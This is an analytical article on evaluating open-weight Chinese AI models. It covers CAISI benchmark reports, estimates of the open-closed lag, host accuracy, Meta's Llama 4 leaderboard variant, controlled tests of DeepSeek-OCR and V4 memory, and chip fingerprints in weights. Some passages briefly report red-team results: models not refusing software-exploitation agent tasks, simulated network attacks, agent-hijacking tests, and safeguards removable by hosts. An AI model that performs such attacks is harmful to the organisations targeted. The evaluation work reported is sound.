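On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 looks about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old. On CAISI's scale, it is closest to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, which is a good protection against selective reporting. Its main graph is less fair, because beside DeepSeek's chosen tests it shows only the CAISI tests on which V4 lagged. Only the full table shows that V4 was level with Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics.

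Contamination could explain part of the difference, as it probably does for some of Qwen's scores. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 points on PortBench, which has never been public, and by 17 on the ARC-AGI-2 questions that CAISI used, which only a few outside parties may have seen. But it also trailed by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. DeepSeek may have concentrated on the skills that well-known benchmarks measure, or V4 may be weaker at security work. Either would produce this pattern without any leaked questions.

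A company that wants a model to answer science questions would therefore hardly notice the eight months, but one that wants a model to rewrite programs probably would.

### An evaluator with an interest

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The American government certainly has a stake in the result, and an unfavourable report from CAISI is useful to people who want restrictions. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared the spread of Chinese open-weight models to that of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid to remove, and called for an American alternative. An article in Just Security proposes that NIST write standards for trustworthy models, and predicts that no Chinese model would come close to meeting them.

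Outsiders also cannot check the tests that count most against V4. CAISI keeps PortBench private so that developers cannot train on it, but this also prevents anyone else from looking for badly written tasks or repeating the result.

Several things count in CAISI's favour. It published its formula, settings and margins of error, and it reported some results favourable to DeepSeek. V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested. On tasks that both models solved, V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and the differences across all seven ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Anyone with enough hardware can rerun the public tests, so CAISI would have risked exposure if it had invented those scores. People outside government who looked at other private benchmarks found a similar lag.

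The Decoder also objects that CAISI shows a widening gap, while the index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, shows a fairly steady one. CAISI itself writes only that the American lead tends to be about eight months. The evidence on whether the lead is growing is mixed, and the answer depends on the index and the starting date.

### Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's reports on other Chinese models follow a similar plan, though it has changed some of the tests. In December 2025, CAISI (2025) described Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model at its release, but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models scored 40.0% on Cybench, a set of security tasks. On CVE-Bench, another security test, K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%, a gap of 13.8 percentage points that is more than modest. K2 Thinking also beat GPT-5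 on one mathematics test, by 93.1% to 91.8%, but was well behind it on agent tasks.

That report covered political censorship but not safeguards against misuse. K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese and 7% when it asked in English, so a tester who used only English would have missed most of the censorship.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how carefully an evaluator has to set up an open model. CAISI tested a version with 8-bit weights, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version, and reproduced Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks to check that the compression had not reduced performance. For the mathematics tests, it used a special prompt that Z.ai gives on the model's Hugging Face page. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without the prompt, so an evaluator who had not read the page would have underestimated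 the model.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in security to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks and ranked roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI thought the first claim was probably right, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, well below even Opus 4.6.

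GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks that CAISI reports for both. On the eighth, a set of security puzzles, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 scored 32%. CAISI's comparisons suggest a larger advance, because it matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 and V4 with the older GPT-5. But CAISI had changed the tests, dropping ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's weakest, and adding a new security benchmark, ExploitBench. Some of the apparent progress between April and June may come from that change.

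The findings on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the agentic tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese ones. It resisted publicly known tricks for hijacking an agent. CAISI cautions that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so these tests show only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone.

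CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot had released the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only security, and they say K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. They estimated K3's overall security ability from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported a score of 21% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, possibly with a slightly different set-up.

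In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how K3 would perform against well-protected companies. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. Now that the weights are public, others can test K3 in areas other than security.

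Outsiders cannot fully repeat the tests of the American models in these comparisons. For the capability tests on GLM-5.2 and K3, the evaluators used versions of the American models without the outer filters that the companies apply to public use. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but an ordinary customer would get more refusals and might record lower scores.

### How far open models are behind

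Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from about two months to ten. Estimates for V4 alone span much of that range. yaroslavvb reports in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that V4 matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis index 2.2 months after Sonnet's release. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. An analysis of about 110 comparisons across 17 benchmarks put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

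| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, used by yaroslavvb | V4 Pro | 2.2 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open model on each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Public benchmarks among the 17 | Best open models | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks among the 17 | Best open models | 8 to 10 months |

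The definition of the lag explains some of the disagreement. For every day of the period, Epoch takes the best open model and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it draws many random samples of the benchmark results and recalculates the scores for each one. If the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch counts it as having caught up. When Epoch instead required the open model's main estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

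The same Epoch scores can put Kimi K2.6 2.5, 5.1 or 8.4 months behind the leading closed models, depending on when the count starts. Moonshot released K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch scores it at 151.6. The closest leading closed model below it is GPT-5, at 150.0, which came out 8.4 months earlier. But GPT-5 stayed near the top until Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, overtook it in November, and counting from that day gives a lag of 5.1 months. If the uncertainty is large enough to treat K2.6 as level with Gemini 3 Pro and the GPT-5.2 models too, the count starts only when Opus 4.6 appeared in February, and the lag is 2.5 months. CAISI's eight months for V4 is also counted from GPT-5's release date, so it would look longer than Epoch's figure even if the two had used identical tests.

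The tests themselves account for much of the rest. Epoch warns that its index may understate the gap between open and closed models, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to public ones. The index also leaves out unreleased closed models. Private benchmarks, however, can overstate the gap. To keep the questions secret, their owners often avoid the developer's own service and run open models through other hosting companies, which may serve them badly.

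A change to Artificial Analysis's index in October 2026 came close to being an experiment. On 26 October, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026), a Korean report on China's pursuit of the American companies, put Kimi K3.1 Pro in fourth place, three points behind the leader. Two days later Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that private questions or hidden answers now account for 60% of its weight. The gap grew to 12 points, with K3.1 Pro at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot had not yet released K3.1 Pro's weights, and the best downloadable models scored 32.

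The models had not changed in those two days, so the whole difference came from the new tests. IT之家 concludes that these tests removed score gains that came from tuning to public questions. That is probably part of the explanation, but the new version also gives more weight to long practical tasks, and open models may really be worse at those. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* marks which tests are private, so readers can compare results on private and public tests.

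A gap between models can be more misleading when it is given as a percentage than when it is given in months. Early in October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported an analyst's finding that Chinese models were only 3% behind, a record low. The figure compares DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score of 81.1 on one benchmark, LiveBench, with Anthropic's 83.4. Later that month, V4.1 Flash scored 32 on the new Artificial Analysis index, 26 points behind the leader.

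Sources disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking, as well as about its size. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, slightly shorter than in 2026. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap had grown since DeepSeek released R1, while yaroslavvb's graph shows it shrinking from almost ten months at the time of V3. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* used a similar graph to predict when open models would catch up. Soon after the index changed, the leading Chinese model scored 47 to Claude Fable 5.2's 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article also cites Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5, and says the gap could grow to nine months.

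A lag of four to eight months fits most of this evidence for the first half of 2026, and eight months is more likely for private tests and long tasks.

### Differences between hosting companies

People who test an open model through a hosting company may blame the model for the company's mistakes. GLM-4.6's widely varying scores on GPQA-Diamond are an extreme example. Artificial Analysis (2026) began measuring such differences systematically in August 2026. It tests the official weights on its own machines, runs the same tests on each hosting service, and reports the service's accuracy as a percentage of its own result. The first models it covered were GLM-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

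Hosts can lose accuracy by storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory, writing faster but less exact routines for the calculations, or introducing bugs. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* uses the same sampling settings for every host and counts a difference as significant only when the host's whole margin of error lies outside the range of the reference, so it can miss a small loss of accuracy. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new version with narrower margins for long inputs.

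Willison says developers often publish weights with loose instructions for a single platform and leave other companies to convert them. He thinks tool use is especially vulnerable to errors in this process, because a model learns to request tools in a particular format and a host may not reproduce it exactly. If a host garbles 1% of tool requests and one garbled request ruins a task, all the requests in a 50-request task will get through intact only 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). A model that should solve 70% of such tasks would then appear to solve about 42%.

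A test like GPQA-Diamond would not reveal this fault, because the model can answer its questions without tools. CAISI's check on V4 therefore gives more confidence in its science scores than in its PortBench score. But CAISI hosted the weights itself and followed DeepSeek's recommendations, so a serious fault is less likely than with an unknown host.

### Llama 4

In April 2025, the model that earned Meta's most impressive score was different from the one Meta released. On 5 April, Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and announced that Maverick had scored 1,417 on LMArena, second only to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On LMArena, visitors type any request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

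Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which, according to a note, Meta had optimised for conversation. Many readers missed this. People who tried the released weights noticed that the LMArena version wrote much longer, chattier answers full of emojis. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to appeal to voters. It changed its rules, published more than 2,000 of the contests, and added the released version of Maverick to the ranking. That version came 32nd, behind models that were many months old.

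A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with all kinds of custom variants, and that the chat version was one of them. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He blamed uneven quality on hosting companies that were still adjusting their software. That could reasonably explain some early complaints, but not why the model on the leaderboard differed from the released one.

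Other measurements also put the released model well below the top. Epoch AI's October 2025 table gives Maverick 129.3 points, slightly less than the 130.0 for a Qwen2.5 model that Epoch dates to September 2024.

At the end of April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. LMArena let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the best. If all 27 had been equally good and each rating had a random error of 10 points, the highest-rated variant would on average have looked about 20 points better than it was. Real variants also differ in style, so a developer can learn what voters like and choose the variant that suits them.

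Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from LMArena's contests, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. A developer with more of this data knows more about what visitors ask and which answers they prefer. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies, but they based much of their case on records of LMArena contests. LMArena disputed some of their figures and defended private testing as a way for developers to learn which version people like best.

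Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 came out. In January 2026, after leaving the company, he told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was not a neutral witness, since he had not led the Llama 4 work and had fallen out with Meta over its direction, but his account agrees with what LMArena had already shown. It does not support the rumour about training on test questions, which nobody has proved.

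The released weights helped expose the substitution within days, because anyone could compare them with the model on the leaderboard. If Maverick had been closed, outsiders would have found it much harder to prove that Meta had given LMArena a different version from the one it offered customers.

### Testing a model without its weights

Closed models raise the same questions about set-up, but outsiders have fewer ways to answer them. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games with no instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for all developers' models, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps from its earlier work. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, while the foundation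 considers the lower score the fair one for comparing models.

Both scores are correct. Someone comparing Astra with a rival should use 62.7%, unless the rival also has a result with its own developer's tools. A customer who will use OpenAI's features may learn more from the 99.9%. A weaker model might have gained little from the same features, so The Next Web's headline went too far in saying that the higher score came from the harness and not the model. Outsiders cannot determine how much each contributed. If they had the weights, they could run Astra with many different harnesses, remove one feature at a time, and look for signs that OpenAI had trained it for its own harness.

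Customers of a paid service can still put new questions to a closed model, measure its speed and price, and compare its answers with another model's. Someone choosing a model for a particular job will probably learn more from testing it on a few hundred examples from that job than from any published index, and doesn't need the weights to do so.

But they cannot hold the model fixed or remove its outer filters. They also cannot keep a private test completely private, because every question goes to the developer's servers. CAISI could run PortBench on V4 without showing DeepSeek any tasks, but it had to send the tasks to a cloud service to run it on GPT-5.5, and trust that nobody would keep them.

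## Controlled tests of single technical claims

A technical report usually gives a score and an explanation for it. Rerunning the benchmark can confirm the score, but the explanation may still be wrong. To test the explanation, outsiders have to change one thing, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score changes as it should if the explanation is right. Two groups have done this with DeepSeek's released weights. One tested whether DeepSeek-OCR really reads text that it stores as an image, and the other tested whether DeepSeek-V4's compressed memory retains all parts of a long text equally well.

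### How a correct score can mislead

Suppose a program copies out the text of a blurred page. It recognises a share v of the words by sight and guesses the others from context, and a share g of its guesses are right. Its accuracy is

v + (1 − v)g

A program with v = 0.85 and g = 0.8 scores 97%, and so does one with v = 0.4 and g = 0.95. Testing on more ordinary pages cannot distinguish them, because the expected score is the same for both and the likelihood ratio is 1. On a page of random letters, where guessing is useless, the first program would score about 85% and the second about 40%.

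A controlled test therefore needs an input for which the rival explanations predict different results. The new input should match the old one in length, layout and anything else that could affect the score. The testers should also run a model that lacks the mechanism, since the new input may be harder for every model. If they have the weights, they can also alter the mechanism.

### DeepSeek-OCR

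*DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) proposed using optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of pictures of text into text, to shorten the input to language models. A model compares each token in a long text with the earlier ones, so ten times as many tokens require about a hundred times as many comparisons. If a picture of a page takes fewer tokens than its text, a model could store old text as pictures.

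DeepSeek-OCR's encoder cuts an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels into 4,096 small squares, then merges every 16 into one, which gives 256 image tokens. A small language model, the decoder, turns these tokens back into text. Smaller images give 100 or 64 tokens. A page of 1,000 text tokens stored as 100 image tokens is compressed tenfold.

In a test on 100 English pages, DeepSeek reported about 97% accuracy in reading text back from images when the text was compressed less than 10 times, and about 60% near 20 times, though the second figure rests on only four pages. Wei and colleagues thought text could potentially be compressed 7 to 20 times, and suggested that a chatbot could shrink the images of older conversation until they faded, like human memories. They acknowledged that OCR alone could not fully validate the idea, and planned to test whether a model could find facts in text stored as images.

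In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (January 2026), Liang, Ying and colleagues at Tohoku University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other institutions asked how much of this accuracy came from the image. They first reran the model on the same pages and found that DeepSeek's headline scores were sound. With 100 image tokens, their scores were within 0.7 points of DeepSeek's in all seven page-length groups. With 64 tokens, six groups agreed to within about two points, and in the seventh the model scored eight points higher than DeepSeek had reported.

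They then printed the text of 112 pages as clean new images and made altered versions in the same way. In one version, they replaced important words with absurd but similar-looking ones, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly". In others, they swapped or shuffled letters within some words. The most extreme version contained only made-up words of 2 to 10 random letters, and its pages had the same distribution of lengths as the originals.

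| Text in the image | 64 image tokens | 100 image tokens | 256 image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Absurd words substituted | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
| Random letters only | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

The study's abstract reports a fall from roughly 90% to 20%, but that applies only to the smallest setting. When the decoder made errors, it replaced the text on the page with more likely text, reading "Squeaker" as "Square" and correcting "ayreadl" to "already".

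The paper contains at least one mistake. Its detailed results for shuffling letters in 5% and 10% of words are identical for every page length, although the averages differ, so one set was probably copied by mistake. This does not affect the results for random letters.

### Comparing DeepSeek-OCR with other readers

Liang and colleagues say their comparison covers 13 models, but two of these are DeepSeek-OCR in different settings. Of the other eleven, nine turn an image directly into text, as DeepSeek-OCR does: two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, two of MonkeyOCR, and dots.ocr, GOT-OCR, SmolDocling, Nougat and HunyuanOCR. The other two, PaddleOCR-v5 and MinerU, are pipelines, which find the text on the page first and recognise the characters in a separate step.

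PaddleOCR-v5 scored 94.4% on ordinary text and 89.5% on random letters, which shows that the random pages were legible. MinerU failed on both kinds of page because it treated the whole image as one block. Most of the direct models lost between 37 and 60 points. For example, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL fell from 98.7% to 56.8%. The larger MonkeyOCR did much better, scoring 80.0% on random letters.

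Compression makes DeepSeek-OCR more dependent on language patterns, since its score on random letters fell steeply as it used fewer image tokens. But compression is not the only reason for the dependence. With 256 image tokens, DeepSeek-OCR scored 61.7% on random letters, compared with 46.9% for the smaller Qwen model, which used an average of 3,949 image tokens per page on a different test in DeepSeek's report.

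Liang and colleagues go further and say that most of the accuracy in the compressed settings comes from "linguistic hallucination, not visual recognition". This seems too strong. By the formula above, if the smallest setting could recognise only 19.8% of words by sight, it would have to guess 85% of the others correctly to reach 88.0% on ordinary text. A language model could hardly do that with four words in five missing. More likely, the decoder gets partial information about nearly every word from the image, such as its length and a few letters, and uses context to choose between the possibilities.

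Random letters remove the language patterns, but they also put more information on the page. A letter chosen at random from the 52 capital and small letters carries log₂ 52 = 5.7 bits of information, while Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that a letter of ordinary English carries only about one. A page of random letters therefore has several times as much information to fit into the same number of image tokens. Ordinary file compression also relies on predictable text. But lack of room cannot easily explain all the errors, because with 256 image tokens DeepSeek-OCR got more than a third of the random text wrong even on the shortest pages.

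Li Bojie, a computer scientist who runs a start-up in Beijing, thinks learned patterns can help with unclear manuscripts but become a weakness when the print is clear, Lebanon24 reports. A historian reading a damaged letter may want the most likely word, but someone storing a contract needs the exact name or account number, which context cannot supply. Liang and colleagues did not extensively test code, formulas or dense tables, which also contain many details that are hard to guess. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Lebanon24.

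### Two weaker tests of DeepSeek-OCR

Liang and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-OCR four-option questions about the pages. It got about 20% right, while ordinary language models given the text got over 90%. They concluded that the compression destroyed the meaning needed for reasoning. But when they gave DeepSeek-OCR's own decoder the uncompressed text, it got only 27.7% right, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. The decoder could not answer the questions even without compression, so its failure with images is almost no evidence of what the images preserved. DeepSeek had also warned that the model was not a chatbot.

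Researchers tested DeepSeek's model on stories of up to 20,000 tokens, rendered as images, and found that its output collapsed somewhere between 8,500 and 10,500 tokens. They blame the limited amount of information an image can hold. If that were the whole reason, more image tokens should have helped, but the model collapsed at 8,500 text tokens whether it had 256 image tokens or 400. DeepSeek had trained it on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so it may never have learned to write anything longer.

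The test shows serious errors well before that point. With 256 image tokens, the model copied the opening of one story almost perfectly when the text was 2,500 tokens long, but invented much of it when the text was 3,000 tokens long. The longer text was compressed about 12 times, a level at which DeepSeek's own test gave almost 90% accuracy.

### DeepSeek-V4's compressed memory

V4 shortens text without turning it into an image. DeepSeek had already shrunk the keys and values that a model stores for each earlier token, and V4 also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens. *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU--GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) describes a version with 43 layers, of which 21 compress the stored information by a factor of 4 and 20 by a factor of 128. Only the most recent tokens also keep their exact entries. The model compresses the entries before it sees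 a later question, so it cannot use that question to select which details to keep.

*Periodic Weak Spots* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a token's place within such a group affects how well the model can recall it. The preprint is dated 30 September 2026 and had not been peer reviewed. The press picked it up in October. The lead researchers, from Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley, did the work as interns at ByteDance, whose models compete with DeepSeek's.

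They first gave the base model of V4-Flash, the smaller V4, a line of DeepSeek's own code to complete. The line ended in "FP", and the correct continuation was "8". They put a decorative comment before the code and varied only its length, from 24 to 39 tokens, by changing the number of equals signs in it. When the length divided by four left a remainder of 2 or 3, the model gave "8" the higher probability. When the remainder was 0 or 1, it gave the higher probability to "32", which is wrong. The errors repeated every four tokens, the same interval at which V4 starts a new summary in its less compressed layers. DeepSeek's V3.1 base model, which does not merge tokens, gave the wrong answer the higher probability for only 4 of 64 such inputs.

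A few striking lines of code cannot show how common the problem is, so Zhu and colleagues wrote prompts of 128,000 tokens containing about 16,000 key-value pairs, like entries in a dictionary. They then asked for the value of a key near the middle. They sorted the prompts into eight groups by the key's position and kept the pairs, the total length and the place of the question the same. The key's average position in the text was also the same for every group, so a general tendency to forget the middle of long texts could not explain a difference between them.

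The gap between the best and worst positions reached 40.2 percentage points for the base model of V4-Flash. The base model of V4-Pro had a gap of 34.8 points, and further training reduced the gaps to 19.1 points for V4-Flash and 14.8 for V4-Pro, according to 雷峰网's *字节发现 DeepSeek 隐藏 Bug，加点空格，模型翻车* (roughly, "ByteDance finds a hidden bug in DeepSeek, and a few extra spaces trip up the model").

V4.1-Flash, which starts a new summary every two tokens, had a gap of only 6.1 points, but all four groups with even positions did better than all four with odd ones. If position made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 70.

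An average can hide such a weakness. A model that found 95% of facts at three of four positions and 55% at the fourth would score 85% overall. That score would be accurate, but a reader would be wrong to infer from it that the memory kept every fact about equally well. Nothing in the preprint casts doubt on V4's overall benchmark scores.

### Models trained for comparison

V4 differs from older models in many ways, and Zhu and colleagues could not retrain it without compression. Instead, they trained small models from scratch, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B. The only substantial difference between the models was that some had ordinary memory and others had compressed memory. They tested these models on shorter lists of 64 pairs.

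Accuracy in all the compressed models varied with position in a repeating pattern, with gaps of up to 78 points. In the ordinary models, the gap never exceeded 6.1 points and there was no comparable pattern. When the researchers started a new summary every 4, 6, 8 or 12 tokens, the pattern repeated at about the same interval. This is strong evidence that the summary interval causes the pattern, because few other explanations would predict all four results. One compressed model almost matched its ordinary counterpart in average accuracy, but scored 9.9% at its worst position, compared with 58.4% for the ordinary model.

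They also ruled out the most obvious explanation, that a summary's boundary sometimes separates a key from its value. With groups of eight tokens, this happens only when the key is last in its group, but accuracy still varied by more than 50 points among the other seven positions.

In most of these models, each summary is a weighted average of the tokens in its group:

summary = α₁C₁h₁ + α₂C₂h₂ + … + α₈C₈h₈

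Here hᵢ is the model's internal representation of token i, Cᵢ is a table of weights that transforms it, and the αs add up to 1. If α₃ is close to 1, the summary keeps the third token and loses most of the rest. During training, some parts of the model developed a lasting bias toward particular positions in the group. When Zhu and colleagues disabled one of these parts, the model mainly failed to recall facts at the positions that part was biased toward.

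They then shifted the learned preferences by one to three places in five of the models. The pattern of strong and weak positions largely moved with them, as expected if the preferences help cause it. But preferences cannot be the whole cause, because models that gave every token equal weight also had weak positions. A mathematical analysis of a simplified model suggests that preferences develop because mixing several tokens makes it harder to match a summary to a later question, so training favours keeping one. The analysis does not guarantee that different parts will keep different tokens.

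The evidence about V4 itself is less complete. Disabling layers of the V4-Flash base model also affected some positions more than others, in a pattern that repeated every four tokens, but Zhu and colleagues caution that their results do not establish a universal cause in large models. Their retrieval test, like the random letters in the DeepSeek-OCR study, uses arbitrary values that a model cannot work out from context. Users could see smaller effects with a document such as a contract, where an important clause spans many tokens and may be repeated elsewhere. The code example shows only that the effect can also occur in ordinary text.

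This evidence doesn't support 雷峰网's claim that Meta's Llama 3 has a similar problem, because Llama 3 keeps entries for every token. 雷峰网 also presents V4.1's shorter groups as DeepSeek's attempt to solve the problem. The change was not a response to Zhu and colleagues, because DeepSeek published its report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), before they described what they believe is the first finding of its kind. Neither 雷峰网 nor TechNode's *ByteDance researchers identify cause of inconsistent long-context retrieval in DeepSeek models* (2026) reports any response from DeepSeek.

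ByteDance had a motive to look for faults in a rival's model, but anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests on DeepSeek's weights. Customers of a closed model could also add a few characters to a prompt and see whether the answers change at regular intervals, but they could not disable the model's layers to find out why.

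## What published weights reveal about how a model was made

Outsiders can search a model's published weights for facts that the technical report leaves out, such as which chips the developer used or whose model it started from. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported that six recent models from four Chinese companies contain number patterns typical of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need an American licence for export to China. His report, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, gives strong evidence about which chips produced the models' starting values and weaker evidence about which chips trained them. It can't show where those chips were.

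### How a chip leaves a pattern

Before training begins, the developer fills the model's tables with small random numbers, a step called initialisation. The numbers come from a generator, a formula that turns one chosen number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the numbers.

PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, divides this job among many workers that run in parallel on a graphics chip. Each worker has its own sequence and fills positions at regular intervals. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, repeats a small example of DePue's. With 48 workers, worker 1 fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, it fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Position 49 therefore holds worker 1's second number in the first case and worker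 9's second number in the second. With T workers, the kth number from worker w goes to position

p = w + (k − 1)T

The number of workers depends on the chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, Hopper and Blackwell chips both run 2,048 workers on each of their processing units for large tables, but they have different numbers of units:

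| Nvidia chips | Processing units | Workers (T) |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200, H800 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 |

With the same seed, the first 270,336 numbers in a large table are the same on all these chips. The tables differ from the next position on, which holds worker 1's second number on a Hopper chip and worker 270,337's first number on a Blackwell chip. Chips listed in the same row of the chip table produce identical patterns, so outsiders cannot use this method to tell an H800 from an H100.

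Training changes most, but not all, of a model's starting values. A language model has a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and developers usually reserve some tokens for later use. If a token never appears in the training text, the training algorithm may never correct its row. Many training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step, but this preserves the pattern the numbers form. Even heavily changed weights can keep a faint resemblance to their starting values, which someone can detect by comparing millions of them.

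### Finding the seed

DePue did not know the developers' seeds, so he tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout and compared the results with values that seemed to have survived training. He then tested the settings he found on weights he had kept out of the search.

With so many combinations, some will match fairly well by chance. The correlation between two unrelated lists of n numbers varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so a correlation of r is about r√n standard deviations from zero. Over a million weights, a correlation of only 0.02 is 20 standard deviations from zero. The highest correlation among M unrelated combinations should be roughly √(2 ln M) standard deviations from zero, or about 7.7 for 6 trillion combinations.

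Unemployment Labs puts the best match that luck could produce at about 8 standard deviations. The strongest result for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385, and the weakest single test in the report reached 20, so luck is not a serious explanation. But these figures don't show whether some other machine could have produced the same layout, and a result of 1,385 should give readers hardly any more confidence than one of 49.

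### Tests on real chips

For three models, DePue also ran PyTorch on rented or borrowed hardware to see whether it would produce the surviving values. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian report whose title means roughly that Chinese AI models contain fingerprints of banned Blackwell chips, says that an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values that he tested from DeepSeek-V3. Those values make up eight rows of the 7,168 numbers that V3 uses for each token. A Blackwell B300 could not reproduce them.

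For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the results were reversed. The B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows bit for bit. Another 16 rows were highly correlated with the B300's output, and training had partly changed the remaining eight. The H100 reproduced none of them. DePue had recovered the same seed from both models, so the comparison came close to a controlled experiment in which only the chip changed. Changing the seed by one eliminated the matches.

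A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Soha's Vietnamese article *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) describes the match as a very high correlation, so it may not have been exact to the last bit.

The result for V3 agrees with DeepSeek's technical report, which says the company trained the model on H800s. But the test cannot rule out H100s, which the United States had already barred from export to China. It therefore makes SemiAnalysis's claim that DeepSeek also had about 10,000 H100s neither more nor less plausible.

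DePue also checked 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and his results matched the disclosures every time. That is a good record, though a method that was wrong about one model in ten would still get 24 right in a row 8% of the time (0.9²⁴). Perhaps the most useful comparison he describes is with Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nvidia's report names the GB200 for one phase of the model's training, and DePue found the layout of a chip with 152 units, as he had for K3.

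His main results were:

| Developer | Earlier model, matching Hopper | Later models, matching Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (B200 or B300) and V4-Pro (GB200 or GB300), April 2026 |
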